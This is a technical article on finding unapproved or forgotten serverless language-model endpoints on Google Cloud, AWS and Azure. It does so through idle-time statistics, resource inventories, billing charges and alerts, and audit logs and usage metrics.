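The same simulation shows how idle time is distributed. The table assumes that waking takes five seconds and that any number of requests may be delayed. A stop is a period when the service has released its GPUs.

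| Idle window | GPU time freed | Wake-ups per GPU per day | Median stop | Freed time in stops of an hour or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 52.6% | 194 | 29 seconds | 54% |
| 60 seconds | 47.8% | 99 | 62 seconds | 59% |
| 5 minutes | 37.1% | 16 | 287 seconds | 74% |
| 30 minutes | 26.7% | 2.8 | 29 minutes | 90% |

With a 60-second window, half of all stops lasted about a minute or less, but stops of at least an hour accounted for 59% of the freed time. A few long stops can add up to more time than many short ones. For example, if a service stops sixty times for one minute and once for three hours, its median stop is one minute, but the three-hour stop makes up three-quarters of its stopped time.

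The simulation counts idle time from when a request arrives, not from when the answer is finished, so it overstates idle time for models that write long answers. The percentages will also differ on platforms with busier models. Still, these services were handling real requests, and their GPUs could have been off for nearly half the week.

By a rough estimate from these figures, idleness is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose ordinary endpoints in an account are stopped 47.8% of the time and an unapproved one is always stopped, which makes idleness the strongest evidence it could be. Finding an endpoint stopped at a random moment then multiplies the odds that it is unapproved by 1 / 0.478, or about 2.1. If one endpoint in 1,000 is unapproved, the chance that a stopped one is unapproved is about one in 480.

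A long stop is only slightly stronger evidence. Stops of an hour or more make up 59% of the 47.8%, or about 28% of all GPU time, so finding an endpoint in one multiplies the odds by at most 3.5. The owner would learn more from the endpoint's definition, which identifies the image and the service identity, and from asking whether anyone in the organisation recognises them.

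## Does an idle model appear in a cloud inventory?

An idle model's definition appears in a resource inventory if the inventory covers that type of resource, reads the account and region that hold the model, and has recent enough data. The owner then has to recognise the entry, which some services label as a model and others as an ordinary web application.

### Instance lists miss running models too

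A Cloud Run replica runs on a machine that Google owns and manages. The customer's project contains the service but no virtual machine, so Compute Engine's instance list stays empty even while the model is generating an answer. Similarly, AWS operates the machines behind a SageMaker endpoint, and they normally don't appear in the customer's list of EC2 virtual machines, even if the endpoint runs all day.

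Scale to zero therefore doesn't explain why a model is missing from this list. If an owner kept one replica of every serverless endpoint running at all times, the bill would go up but the instance list would stay the same.

| | In the instance list? | In the resource inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine, running | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual machine, stopped | Yes, unless the list shows only running machines | Yes |
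| Serverless endpoint, in use | Usually not | Yes, if the inventory covers it |
| Serverless endpoint, at zero | No | Yes, if the inventory covers it |

An idle model does not appear in the account's instance list. It can still appear in a resource inventory, although a particular inventory may omit it, as AWS's did until recently.

### What each provider's inventory covers

AWS Config, the resource inventory on AWS, records each resource's configuration and any changes to it. It did not cover SageMaker endpoints until 3 June 2026, when AWS (2026) added them along with eight other resource types. Before then, even a customer who recorded everything AWS Config supported would have found no SageMaker endpoints there, idle or busy. AWS (2025) had added 49 types the previous November, some of them for SageMaker and Bedrock, so a company that last checked the coverage a year ago should check again.

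The new resource type probably covers real-time, asynchronous and serverless inference, since the customer creates a SageMaker endpoint for each. But AWS Config automatically starts recording it only for customers who chose to record all resource types. A customer who picked particular types, perhaps to save money, has to add this one. Until then, the customer can find the same endpoints in SageMaker's own list.

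Google's Cloud Asset Inventory covers both Cloud Run and Agent Platform, which it still calls Vertex AI, but it updates Cloud Run faster. According to Google Cloud's *Asset types*, almost all changes appear within minutes unless the list notes an exception, and it notes none for Cloud Run. Agent Platform data updates every seven hours, or later if an update fails, and its change history may be incomplete. Google Cloud also says the inventory can, in rare cases, miss a change to any resource. Owners can get a current answer by listing the endpoints through Agent Platform itself, and can use logs of creation events to fill gaps in the history.

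The inventory's record of an endpoint has changed too. In September 2024, Google Cloud's *Supported asset types* warned that Vertex AI endpoints appeared without the field that identifies the models deployed on them. Google Cloud has since dropped the warning, so an owner can probably now tell an endpoint with a model from an empty one. This matters because Google Cloud removes a model after more than 30 days scaled to zero but probably leaves the endpoint behind. In April 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Asset Inventory release notes*, the inventory also began covering deployment resource pools, which are sets of machines that several models can share.

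Azure Resource Graph is Microsoft's equivalent. Azure's management system notifies it of each change, and a regular full scan picks up any changes that the notifications missed. The delay is typically a few seconds, according to Microsoft's *Azure Resources Graph (ARG) GET/LIST API*. Microsoft treats each service's own interface as the final authority and recommends using it when Resource Graph is out of date. Container Apps are ordinary Azure resources, so they should appear in Resource Graph. An administrator can confirm this in Resource Graph Explorer's schema browser, which lists the supported types.

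### Which accounts and regions a search includes

A large company may have hundreds of cloud accounts, and a search can find the model only if it covers the account that holds it. The providers respond differently when the person searching has too little access.

On Google Cloud, a search can cover a single project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. An administrator needs a specific permission for the scope they choose. If they don't have it, Google Cloud rejects the request with an error, so they know that something is wrong.

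Azure can instead return a partial answer. Customers keep their resources in subscriptions, and Resource Graph returns results only from those the person searching can read, without indicating that it has left any out. If a company has 40 subscriptions and an administrator can read only 34, the administrator's search for apps with GPUs would return a normal-looking list that omits any model in the other six. To avoid this, the company can run the search from an account with read access to every subscription and check the number of subscriptions searched against the number it pays for.

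AWS Config keeps separate records for each account and region, and the customer has to switch it on in each. A feature called an aggregator combines the records in one place but can't create missing ones, so the owner should first confirm that recording is on everywhere, including in regions the company doesn't use.

AWS Config supports the SageMaker endpoint resource type in every standard region that has such endpoints, and AWS extended this support to the two China regions on 16 June (AWS, 2026). But AWS Config supports fewer resource types in some regions than in others. AWS updates its list of supported types at the beginning of each month and keeps a separate list by region.

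### Where to find the GPU setting

A list of every endpoint and service in a large organisation may be too long to read. Searching for GPUs would shorten it, but none of the three inventories lets a user do this just by typing "GPU" into a search box.

On Cloud Run, the GPU setting is part of the service's definition. According to Google Cloud's *Method: searchAllResources*, the inventory's search can return a resource's full definition but can match words only in selected parts of it. A search for "nvidia" that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that no service has a GPU. The owner can instead request the full definition of every Cloud Run service and filter the results with a short script.

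Google Cloud's *Query assets with SQL* describes a more convenient method, which uses SQL, a standard language for querying databases. Each resource type has its own table of details, and a general table holds only the basic facts that all types share, such as name and location. A query about GPUs should therefore go to the table for Cloud Run services. To run these queries in the web console, a customer needs Gemini Cloud Assist or one of the two higher tiers of Security Command Center, Google's security product.

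On SageMaker, customers define the GPU hardware in a separate endpoint configuration, which the endpoint refers to. AWS Config's query language covers only some of the resource types that AWS Config records, so the owner may have to read the endpoint configurations through SageMaker.

AWS Config can also check settings automatically. One ready-made rule, *sagemaker-endpoint-configuration-kms-key-configured*, periodically tests whether each endpoint configuration specifies an encryption key. AWS doesn't offer this rule in 13 regions. A company could write a similar rule for GPU machine types.

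Azure Container Apps attaches the GPU to a workload profile, which describes the hardware available to apps in a shared environment. Customers can assign each app to any profile in its environment. The GPU profile types have easily recognisable names, Consumption-GPU-NC8as-T4 and Consumption-GPU-NC24-A100. An owner can first search for environments that have one of these profiles and then for the apps assigned to it. Resource Graph also shows configuration changes from the last 14 days, so the owner can see whether someone added a GPU profile in that time.

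| Where the model runs | Where its GPU setting is | The service's own list |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud Run | Service definition | Services in Cloud Run |
| Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Settings of the model deployed on the endpoint | Endpoints in Agent Platform |
| SageMaker endpoint | Separate endpoint configuration | ListEndpoints |
| Bedrock Custom Model Import | None, since AWS chooses the hardware | ListImportedModels |
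| Azure Container Apps | Workload profile in the app's environment | Apps in Container Apps |

For Bedrock, the list of imported models is the simplest check. It contains only models, and an owner can use it without first finding out whether AWS Config covers imported models.

### The same model under two labels

Suppose someone at a law firm deploys an 8-billion-parameter model for reading leases on both Agent Platform and Cloud Run. Each copy uses the same weights, has one L4 GPU, and has scaled to zero.

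In Cloud Asset Inventory, the Agent Platform copy has the type aiplatform.googleapis.com/Endpoint, which Google Cloud lists for its machine-learning platform. Anyone who reads the type can tell that the endpoint is meant to serve a model. The Cloud Run copy has the type run.googleapis.com/Service, which shows how the software runs but not what it is for. The firm's website and holiday-booking form have the same type if they also run on Cloud Run.

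| Question | Agent Platform copy | Cloud Run copy |
|---|---|---|
| Which virtual machines with GPUs are running? | Not found | Not found |
| Which Vertex AI endpoints exist? | Found | Not found |
| Which Cloud Run services exist? | Not found | Listed, but among all the others |
| Which Cloud Run services have a GPU? | Not found | Found |
| Which resources have "lease" in their name? | Depends on the name | Depends on the name |

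Only the search by name could find both copies, and only if whoever deployed them chose a helpful name. An owner who asks for all the company's AI models will probably get only the Vertex AI endpoints, and so miss the Cloud Run copy.

The same problem can arise in security software. Google Cloud's published list of resources available through Security Command Center's Assets interface includes Vertex AI endpoints and models but not Cloud Run services. A tool that relied on this interface alone would find one copy of the lease model and miss the other. Querying the full Cloud Asset Inventory would find both, because the interface offers only part of it.

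An administrator looking for language models on Cloud Run has good reason to start with the services that have GPUs. If a company has 300 Cloud Run services and eight of them have GPUs, the administrator could easily read those eight definitions in a morning. A GPU doesn't prove that a service hosts a language model, since Google Cloud also recommends GPUs on Cloud Run for converting video and rendering 3D graphics. Small models can also run slowly on ordinary processors, so a service without a GPU may still host one.

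An administrator can next check the container image. An image built on vLLM almost certainly serves a language model, and the administrator can list the software inside even if the image's name is uninformative. Mounted storage, a bucket or disk that the platform connects to the container when it starts, is another clue. The lease model's 16 GB of weights are far more than most web applications need to load. A service with no mounted storage may still download its weights from elsewhere, as the image generator in Microsoft's tutorial does.

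The owner may also want to know who can send requests to the service. Cloud Asset Inventory is less suitable for this because its copy of access policies can be about 36 hours out of date. Cloud Run can supply the current policy.

### How commercial tools look for models

Several security companies sell tools that list the AI models and AI software in a customer's cloud accounts. These tools generally read cloud interfaces, scan container images or observe running processes, and many combine these methods.

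A tool that reads cloud interfaces retrieves the same definitions from the provider that an administrator could look up. It works just as well at zero replicas, but it needs access to those interfaces and misses anything they omit. The company JupiterOne makes one such tool. According to its set-up guide, *Google Cloud*, the tool can automatically discover every project in an organisation if it has the right permissions. The customer has to enable each service's interface in a main project and in every project the tool should read.

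A company that doesn't think it uses Cloud Run might not enable that service's interface in the main project. The tool might then collect nothing about Cloud Run from the one project where someone does use it. The company can avoid this by enabling the interfaces of all services that can host a model, even where it expects to find none.

Even with full access, the tool needs a rule for deciding which services count as AI. A buyer can test the rule by deploying a small, harmless model on Cloud Run, letting it scale to zero, and checking whether the tool lists it as a model, as a web service, or not at all.

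Image scanning also works when an endpoint has scaled to zero, because the image is still in its registry. The scanner looks in the image for weight files or for software used to run models, such as vLLM, so it is a good remedy for the classification problem on Cloud Run. It won't find weights that the customer stores separately, but it can recognise the serving software. If the image is in a registry outside the account, the scanner has to follow the address in the endpoint's definition, so it works best together with a tool that reads cloud interfaces.

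Observing running processes can't detect a model that has scaled to zero, because none of its processes are running. This method uses a sensor, a small program that runs alongside other software and reports what starts. On Cloud Run, the customer can't install a sensor on Google's machine and would have to put it in the container, which an employee running a quick trial is unlikely to do. Sensors are more useful on virtual machines that the company manages itself, where they can detect a model that downloads its weights after starting. An image scan would miss such a model.

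Most surveys on unrecorded AI come from companies that sell tools to detect it and benefit from a high figure. A questionnaire sent to security managers measures what they know or suspect, not what is in their accounts. A vendor's count from its own scans is closer to direct evidence, but it covers only the vendor's customers, who may have bought the tool because they already had a problem. Many of these surveys also count employees who use public chatbots without permission, which creates no endpoint in the company's cloud account. A high percentage for "unrecorded AI" is therefore not the share of companies with an unapproved endpoint. To estimate that share, researchers would need to list every endpoint in a random sample of accounts and ask the owners which ones they had authorised.

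## Does a rarely used model show up in the bill?

Even a single request to a serverless GPU endpoint should produce a charge. A model appears on the bill only through the GPU time and storage its owner pays for, while an inventory can list a model that has never answered a request. Whether anyone notices the charge depends mostly on how much else the account spends and what kind of alert the owner has set.

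### How GPU time becomes a billing line

While a replica runs, the cloud service measures the GPU time, processor time and memory it uses. The provider's billing system multiplies each amount by its price and adds the result to the matching line of the bill. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run pricing* lists separate prices for each type of GPU, for processor time and for memory, so one GPU replica adds to at least three lines.

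The charge takes time to appear. On Google Cloud, actual costs usually reach the billing reports within a day but sometimes take longer, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*. The data in AWS's cost reports can be up to 24 hours old. For Azure, a handbook published by Packt gives a delay of 8 to 24 hours. The timing depends partly on how often each service reports its usage, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*.

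Faults can add to the delay. In January 2026, a technical problem held up exports of Google's billing data to BigQuery, the database service where many customers analyse it. Terra's *Google delays in Billing data export to BigQuery* (2026) advised users to check costs in Google's web console in the meantime. But a late charge stays on record, so if someone tries out a model for an hour on Monday, an administrator can normally find the cost by Wednesday, even though the GPU is no longer in use.

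### What "pay per request" gets wrong

People sometimes describe serverless hosting as "pay per request", which is nearly right for an ordinary Cloud Run service. By default, Google charges a small fee per million requests, and also charges for processor and memory time while a replica is starting, handling requests or shutting down. Google Cloud's *Billing settings for services* calls this request-based billing.

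Google requires a service with a GPU to use instance-based billing, which has no request fee. It charges for the entire time a replica exists, with a minimum of one minute.

Azure Container Apps charges by the second for the GPU, on top of processor time and memory, according to Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps pricing*. Microsoft bills replicas while they are running, which presumably includes the idle window. It also charges for requests, but the first two million per subscription each month are free, and a rarely used model is unlikely to exceed that allowance.

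Bedrock bills imported models in five-minute windows. AWS gives this formula in its cost guide:

cost = copies × units per copy × price per unit per minute × (number of 5-minute windows / 60)

The formula is almost certainly wrong. The price is per minute, so the last term should be a number of minutes, and each window contains five:

cost = copies × units per copy × price per unit per minute × (number of 5-minute windows × 5)

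AWS also describes the price as per unit per minute in an article for public-sector customers. Metal Toad, a cloud consultancy, quotes a rate of $0.0785 and calculates that a two-unit model costs about $0.79 for five minutes. The corrected formula gives the same answer, but the published one gives about a quarter of a cent, 300 times less. An owner who relied on the published formula could dismiss a substantial charge as trivial. Metal Toad's rate may be out of date, and AWS lists the current one on its Bedrock pricing page.

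It is also unclear whether AWS charges for the time, typically an hour, that an imported model sits idle before Bedrock removes its running copy. In the public-sector article, AWS refers to minutes of "active inference", which suggests that it doesn't. In a training course, Salesforce says the charge depends on how long each copy is active, which could include the idle time. A single request to the two-unit model would cost about $0.79 without the idle time and more than $9 with it. An owner can settle this by comparing the bill with ModelCopy, the AWS metric for the number of running copies.

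### The price of a 96 GB GPU on Cloud Run

At Google Cloud's August 2026 prices, a Cloud Run replica with the 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 and the minimum processor and memory costs $3.19 an hour:

| Item | Amount | Price per unit per second | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 1 | $0.00036522 | $1.31 |
| Processor cores | 20 | $0.000018 | $1.30 |
| Memory | 80 GiB | $0.000002 | $0.58 |
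| Total | | | $3.19 |

Running this replica continuously for 30 days would cost about $2,294. One billed hour a day would cost $96 over the same period. In an account that spends $200,000 a month, $96 is about 0.05% of the total.

Only about $39 of the $96 appears on the bill's GPU line. The other $57 is billed as processor time and memory, which may be combined with charges from other Cloud Run services. An owner who finds a small GPU charge can therefore expect the model's full cost to be about two and a half times that charge.

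Google gives each billing account some free processor time and memory every month, worth about $5 at these prices, but no free GPU time. A GPU line of about two cents should therefore appear on the bill after the first billed minute.

These figures exclude zonal redundancy, which Google turns on by default for new services. It raises the price to $3.92 an hour, or about $118 a month for an hour of use a day. But the automatic GPU quota covers only services without redundancy, so anyone relying on it would pay the lower rate. A smaller model costs less in either case. The law firm's 8-billion-parameter lease model, on an L4 with the minimum processor and memory, would cost about $1.05 an hour without redundancy.

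### Scattered requests can cost as much as constant use

Each isolated question takes up about eleven minutes of GPU time, so five or six add up to a billed hour. If each answer takes only ten seconds, that hour contains about a minute of work.

More frequent requests can keep the replica from stopping at all. Suppose a program sends a request every nine minutes and each takes ten seconds to answer. The 160 daily requests need only 27 minutes of processing, which would cost $1.42 at the rate above. If the replica stays up between requests, Google charges for all 24 hours, or $76, 54 times as much. Over a month the bill would reach the full $2,294, although the GPU would be idle 98% of the time.

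Charges for idle time can surprise even experienced customers. One developer ran a few inference jobs on Cloud Run, expected to pay about $100, and got a bill of about $1,000 because the service had stayed up the whole time. That amount is plausible because, at August 2026 prices, a single L4 replica with the minimum processor and memory and the default zonal redundancy costs $1,024 for 30 days.

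Another customer describes a larger bill in *Google Cloud Run cost me $4,676 in 6 weeks with zero traffic*. To save money, they had removed a setting that kept one replica running, and they blamed the increase on old versions of their services staying active. Each service had 4 processor cores and 16 GiB of memory, according to the post, but it's unclear whether any had a GPU. At list prices, the bill would cover about twelve such replicas running continuously without GPUs, or four or five with an L4 each.

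Both accounts are self-reported, and neither shows how often this happens. They are still good evidence that a lightly used model can be expensive. They are weaker evidence that customers notice a high cost quickly, since the second customer had a $50 billing alert but found out when their credit card was declined.

### What the owner still pays at zero

Scaling to zero stops the charge for the replica but not the charges for stored files. Google bills separately for Artifact Registry, which stores container images and has its own free allowance. Storage charges also continue if a spending cap pauses the model's service.

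Cloud storage generally costs a few cents per gigabyte a month, so storing 70 GB of weights would cost a few dollars a month. This charge appears under storage, often combined with charges for backups and other files, so an owner who looks only at the Cloud Run part of the bill will miss it. An app that downloads its weights from a public library each time it starts may have no storage charge for them.

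Bedrock has a more specific charge, a monthly storage fee for each Custom Model Unit of an imported model, so the model should cost something even in a month without requests. For comparison, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* lists a storage price of $1.95 a month for a fine-tuned model, which a customer has trained further on their own data. A fee this small is easy to overlook in the total, but anyone searching the bill for model storage would find it.

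### Who sees the charge

In a large organisation, the people who see the bill may not know what the models are for. Suppose the law firm has 40 Google Cloud projects under one billing account. The finance department can see a GPU charge in any of them but may not know whether a lease model is supposed to exist. The lawyers who use the model may have no access to the bill.

Google Cloud can show project owners the costs of their own projects. In June 2026, it began previewing a combined view of several projects for people who don't manage billing, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. A project owner is more likely than an accountant to know what an unfamiliar GPU charge is for, if the model is in their project.

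Companies often attach labels, called tags on Azure, to resources so they can divide the bill among teams. This works only if the model has a label. On Azure, a resource doesn't automatically inherit tags from its resource group, and adding a tag later doesn't change past cost data. The usage data for some Azure resources doesn't include their tags.

An untagged model's cost will be included in the total but missing from every team's report. Unapproved models are especially likely to be untagged, so someone should regularly review untagged costs.

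### Three alerts for the same $96

With automatic alerts, the owner doesn't have to read every line of the bill. The table shows how three kinds of alert would respond to a 96 GB replica that runs for one billed hour a day in an account spending $200,000 a month. The anomaly row uses the sample thresholds in Google's guide, a rise of $200 and 20%.

| Alert | Project with no earlier GPU use | Project that already uses many of the same GPUs |
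|---|---|---|
| Total budget of $200,000 | No useful alert | No useful alert |
| Anomaly detection at $200 and 20% | No alert | No alert |
| First GPU charge in a project | Alert, usually within about a day | No alert |

#### A total budget

With a total budget, the owner enters a planned amount and gets an email when spending passes chosen percentages of it. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes this as tracking actual costs against planned ones. The alert depends only on total spending, so $96 for an unapproved model has the same effect as $96 for extra backups.

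If the account's other spending is steady and would reach $200,000 at the end of a 30-day month, adding the model means the account reaches that total about 20 minutes earlier. Even if the model pushes the total over a threshold, the alert email gives no reason to suspect a GPU.

A budget for a smaller part of the account is more useful. Microsoft's *Managing anomalies* recommends creating filtered budgets for specific workloads. A $20 budget for a project that should spend nothing would catch the same $96 within a week.

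#### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection compares current spending with past spending, so it needs a history and a deviation large enough to stand out. Google compares each project with its own past. It sends alerts the next day that list the services, regions and items that contributed most to the rise, according to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*.

Google sets the thresholds automatically from the account's usage, and billing administrators can change them. With thresholds of $200 and 20%, an extra $3.19 a day would not trigger an alert, even in an otherwise empty project. Neither would a replica running all day, which would cost $76. Notification settings apply to every project under the billing account, so a threshold low enough to catch $3 would probably generate many emails about ordinary changes. It is better to remove the filters on the anomalies page from time to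 time, which shows the smaller anomalies without sending an email for each.

In July 2026, Google added a faster version for AI services that uses estimated costs to send alerts 20 to 40 minutes after use. It is unclear whether this covers Cloud Run. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) lists Cloud Run as supported, but Google's guide names only the Gemini API and Vertex AI. Customers can't adjust the thresholds for these early alerts, so a $3 charge might not trigger one even if Cloud Run is covered.

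AWS checks for cost anomalies about three times a day. Since November 2025, it has compared the latest 24 hours with the same period on earlier days, which avoids comparing part of a day with a full one (AWS, 2025). But AWS needs ten days of data before it can detect anomalies in a service the customer hasn't used before. If someone imports the account's first Bedrock model and uses it steadily, that use will be the only baseline when detection begins, so it won't look unusual.

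AWS's detection also excludes models deployed through Bedrock Marketplace, a catalogue that includes models from other companies. AWS recommends using a budget for those charges instead.

Azure's anomaly detection compares a subscription's total daily cost with a forecast based on the previous 60 days. It runs 36 hours after the day ends, according to Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost*. If the $200,000 a month is all in one subscription, its daily cost is about $6,667, and an ordinary fluctuation of 1% is about 20 times the model's $3.19. Microsoft also suggests emailing regular cost charts to the people responsible, because they may notice changes that the detection misses.

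Anomaly detection needs a billing history even when it checks individual billing lines. DoiT, which sells cloud-cost software, monitors each priced item as well as each service. But according to DoiT's *Cost anomalies*, its system reports no anomalies during an initial baseline period. Anomaly detection is therefore better at catching a sudden, expensive rise in a familiar service than the first use of a new one.

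#### A first-use rule

A first-use rule sends an alert when a project gets its first GPU charge. It needs a record of which projects have used GPUs but no estimate of normal spending, and it works as well for a two-cent charge as for a $1,000 one.

The guides to budgets and anomaly detection discussed here don't describe a ready-made alert of this kind. A company can write one by exporting its billing data every day and comparing the GPU lines with a list of projects approved to use GPUs. The alert can't go off until the billing data arrives, so someone running all three automatically granted GPUs continuously could spend about $229 in the first day before it does.

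The rule also has to recognise GPU charges under different names. Azure's billing items for serverless GPUs are called NC T4 v3 and NC A100 v4, so a search for the word "GPU" might not find them. Bedrock charges for Custom Model Units, so the rule should treat a project's first charge for those units as a first use too.

A small budget can do a similar job in a project that doesn't normally use Cloud Run. Google's spend cap budgets cover one service in one project. They send emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, and also pause the service at 100%. With a $10 budget, the first email would come after about an hour and a half of use, plus any reporting delay. In a project with other Cloud Run services, their ordinary costs could use up the budget first.

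A first-use rule helps little in a project that already uses GPUs regularly. If a research team runs ten RTX PRO 6000 cards around the clock, it uses 7,200 GPU hours in 30 days. An unapproved model that uses the same type of card in the same region for an hour a day adds 30 hours to the same billing line, an increase of 0.4%. The rule would trigger only if it also checked for new card types and regions, and the model used a new card type or region.

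The company then needs costs for each endpoint. Google has been adding the names of individual resources to its detailed billing export one service at a time, including the messaging service Pub/Sub in December 2025. If the export identifies the endpoint, the rule can check for a new name instead of a new line. Otherwise, an administrator can compare the endpoints in the resource inventory with the team's list of approved models.

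## What do logs and usage metrics record?

A new charge on the bill shows that someone used a GPU, but usually not who. The provider's logs can often identify the user. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft automatically record who creates an endpoint. The account's owner usually has to turn on and pay for another log to see who sends the endpoint requests or reads its stored weights.

### Two kinds of audit record

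An audit log lists actions in a cloud account, when each happened and which identity took it. Control-plane entries cover changes, such as deploying a revision, importing a model or changing a scaling policy, and data-plane entries cover use, including reads of the stored weights. People use resources far more often than they change them, so data-plane logs can grow very large, and providers generally leave them off by default.

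| Log | Covers | On by default? | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS CloudTrail, management events | Control plane | Yes | 90 days |
| AWS CloudTrail, data events | Data plane | No | Set by the customer |
| Google Cloud, Admin Activity | Control plane | Yes, always | 400 days, fixed |
| Google Cloud, Data Access | Data plane, and reading of settings | No, except for the BigQuery database | 30 days, adjustable |
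| Azure activity log | Control plane | Yes, always | 90 days |
| Azure resource logs | Data plane | No | Set by the customer |

CloudTrail is AWS's audit log. Customers can search the last 90 days of management events for free and can't alter them, according to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history*. To keep events longer, customers can create a trail, which copies them to a storage bucket. AWS delivers one copy of the management events for free but charges for storage.

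Customers can't switch off Google Cloud's control-plane logs, called Admin Activity logs, even by disabling the logging service's interface, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. Google Cloud keeps these logs for 400 days, and customers can't change that period. It keeps Data Access logs for 30 days unless the customer chooses another period.

On Azure, entries usually reach the activity log within 3 to 20 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Activity log in Azure Monitor*. Microsoft describes this log as the only place that stores who created a resource. Azure deletes that information after 90 days, but customers can export it before then to storage that can keep it for up to 12 years.

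Data-plane logging can miss endpoints that the owner doesn't know about. Each Azure resource needs its own diagnostic setting to send its logs anywhere, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings and resource logs*. An unapproved app won't have one unless the person who deployed it added it. The company can solve this with Azure Policy, which can add the setting to new resources automatically. The sample settings in AWS's SageMaker guide select a single endpoint by its identifier. To cover unknown endpoints, an owner would need to select the whole resource type instead.

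Cloud Run is an exception to the rule that data-plane logs are off. It automatically logs each request, according to Google Cloud's *Logging and viewing logs in Cloud Run*. These request logs also cover services that anyone can call without signing in, for which Google's audit logs record no access. Customers can exclude request logs from storage, so an owner who relies on them should check that they aren't excluded.

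### Reconstructing one deployment

Suppose an administrator at the law firm finds the lease model on Cloud Run and wants to know how it got there. The weights are in a storage bucket and the container image is in Google's registry.

| Step | Record | Identity it carries | Exists by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights written to storage | Data Access log | Account that uploaded them | No |
| Image pushed to the registry | Data Access log, probably | Account that pushed it | Probably not |
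| Service created | Admin Activity log | Account that deployed it | Yes |
| GPU allocated | System log entry for the new replica | Service and replica, but no person | Yes |
| First request served | Request log | Usually the caller's network address | Yes |

The first two steps write customer data, which Google counts as data access, so the administrator may find no log of either. The bucket and the registry still show when each file or image arrived. If 16 GB of weights arrived at 10:05 and an employee created the service at 10:40, that employee probably uploaded the weights, though the timing doesn't prove it.

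The Admin Activity entry for the new service is the main evidence. It records the deployer's account and usually the network address the command came from, whether or not the deployer filled in a label or a register.

Cloud Run also logs why it started each new replica. DEPLOYMENT_ROLLOUT means it was checking or introducing a new revision, and AUTOSCALING means it was responding to traffic. The administrator can therefore tell whether a model ran only once, when someone deployed it, or has started again since to handle requests. Each replica has its own identifier, which links its start to the requests it answered.

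Agent Platform logs the creation of an endpoint and the deployment of a model to it as separate operations in the Admin Activity log, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information*. Requests to the model appear in the logs only if the owner has enabled Data Access logs. These cover the usual ways of calling a deployed model, including chat and prediction requests, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*.

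On SageMaker, the administrator has to combine several events to work out what a user deployed. AWS gives sample records in which a user named "intern" creates a model and an endpoint. The model's record contains the address of its image and the role the container uses. The endpoint's record contains only the names of the endpoint and its configuration, so the administrator needs the configuration to link the endpoint to the model and find the machine type.

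The scaling policy and the alarm that scale a SageMaker model up from zero belong to other AWS services, Application Auto Scaling and CloudWatch, so a search for SageMaker events alone would probably miss them. The administrator can instead search for everything the same user did that day.

By default, CloudTrail doesn't record data events, which include uploading weights to an AWS bucket and sending a request to a SageMaker endpoint. Even with data events turned on, it doesn't log the parameters of an ordinary or asynchronous request. The administrator could then learn who called the lease model and when, but would need the application's own logs to see what the caller asked.

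Some of this evidence expires. If the administrator finds the Cloud Run model 45 days after deployment, the request logs from the first 15 days will be gone under the default settings, but the record of the model's creation will remain for almost another year. On AWS and Azure, the default log keeps the deployer's name for 90 days. A company that reviews its endpoints only once a year may therefore not be able to tell who deployed the older ones unless it exports its control-plane logs.

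### Why creation is the best moment to look

Someone has to deploy a model before anyone can use it, and the deployment leaves a control-plane record even if the model never receives a request. This record is logged by default and includes the identity that deployed the model. An alert based on it can also arrive sooner than one based on the bill. On Azure, the record usually appears within 20 minutes, while cost data can take a day.

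Google Cloud's *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs* recommends alerts for particular log events, but choosing the event is difficult. If a company deploys each of its 300 Cloud Run services once every working day, an alert on every deployment would go off 1,500 times a week. If eight of the services have GPUs, an alert limited to those would go off 40 times a week. An alert on a service's first revision with a GPU would go off only when someone creates a GPU service or adds a GPU to an existing one, perhaps a few times a month.

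The rule should cover changes as well as creation, because someone can turn an ordinary web service into a model server by deploying a new revision. It also needs to look up the hardware, because some records, such as SageMaker's for a new endpoint, don't include the machine type. A short script can read it from the definition or configuration when the event arrives. On Bedrock, AWS chooses the hardware, so the rule should respond when someone imports a model.

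CloudTrail Insights, an optional feature that AWS charges extra for, flags unusual rates of management calls. It is probably a poor substitute for a specific rule, because one deployment needs only a handful of calls.

The identity in the record may not be the person responsible for the endpoint. If an employee set it up and forgot about it, the recorded identity is the right person to ask. But an intruder's activity is recorded under the owner of the stolen credentials, who may know nothing about the endpoint, so an unfamiliar network address or an odd hour is a better clue than the name. An AI agent usually acts through a service account or role, and if several agents share one, the log doesn't show which of them acted. Companies can avoid this by giving each agent its own account.

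Logs also record refused attempts. By default, Google Cloud logs actions it blocks because of a security policy, and CloudTrail includes the reason when AWS denies a call. An intruder who doesn't know what a stolen key can do may cause several refusals before a deployment succeeds. A new employee with the wrong role may do the same, so a run of refusals is a reason to ask questions but only weak evidence of an intrusion.

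### Signals while the model is in use

An owner who misses the deployment may still notice the endpoint in its usage metrics. These are measurements over time, such as requests per minute, and don't identify who made the requests. Google Cloud automatically captures metrics for Cloud Run while a service is running, including replica and request counts, start-up times, GPU use, and bytes sent and received. Microsoft also collects basic metrics for Azure resources without any set-up. Metrics therefore show that someone is using an endpoint even when the data-plane log is off.

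Replica counts show when a model starts and stops. On Bedrock, the ModelCopy metric provides this count for imported models. But any service that scales to zero produces the same pattern. An alert on every rise from zero would therefore be useless on a platform with many legitimate models, though it could work in a project that should have none.

Request counts can help distinguish a forgotten model from one in use. If an endpoint gets a few requests every weekday afternoon, a person is probably using it. One that gets a request exactly every five minutes is more likely to be receiving health checks, or the test requests that some customers send to keep a model loaded. Scanners that probe public web addresses can also add requests, and can even start a model that has scaled to zero. On Cloud Run, the request log records where each request came from, which is usually enough to tell these sources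 apart.

Start-up times are more distinctive, especially on Cloud Run, where a model server has the same label as a website. Most web applications start in seconds, so a Cloud Run service that regularly takes a minute is worth checking. Some large business applications also start slowly, as does other software that loads a lot of data. A server that loads its model only when the first request arrives may start quickly, but the delay then appears in the response time for that request.

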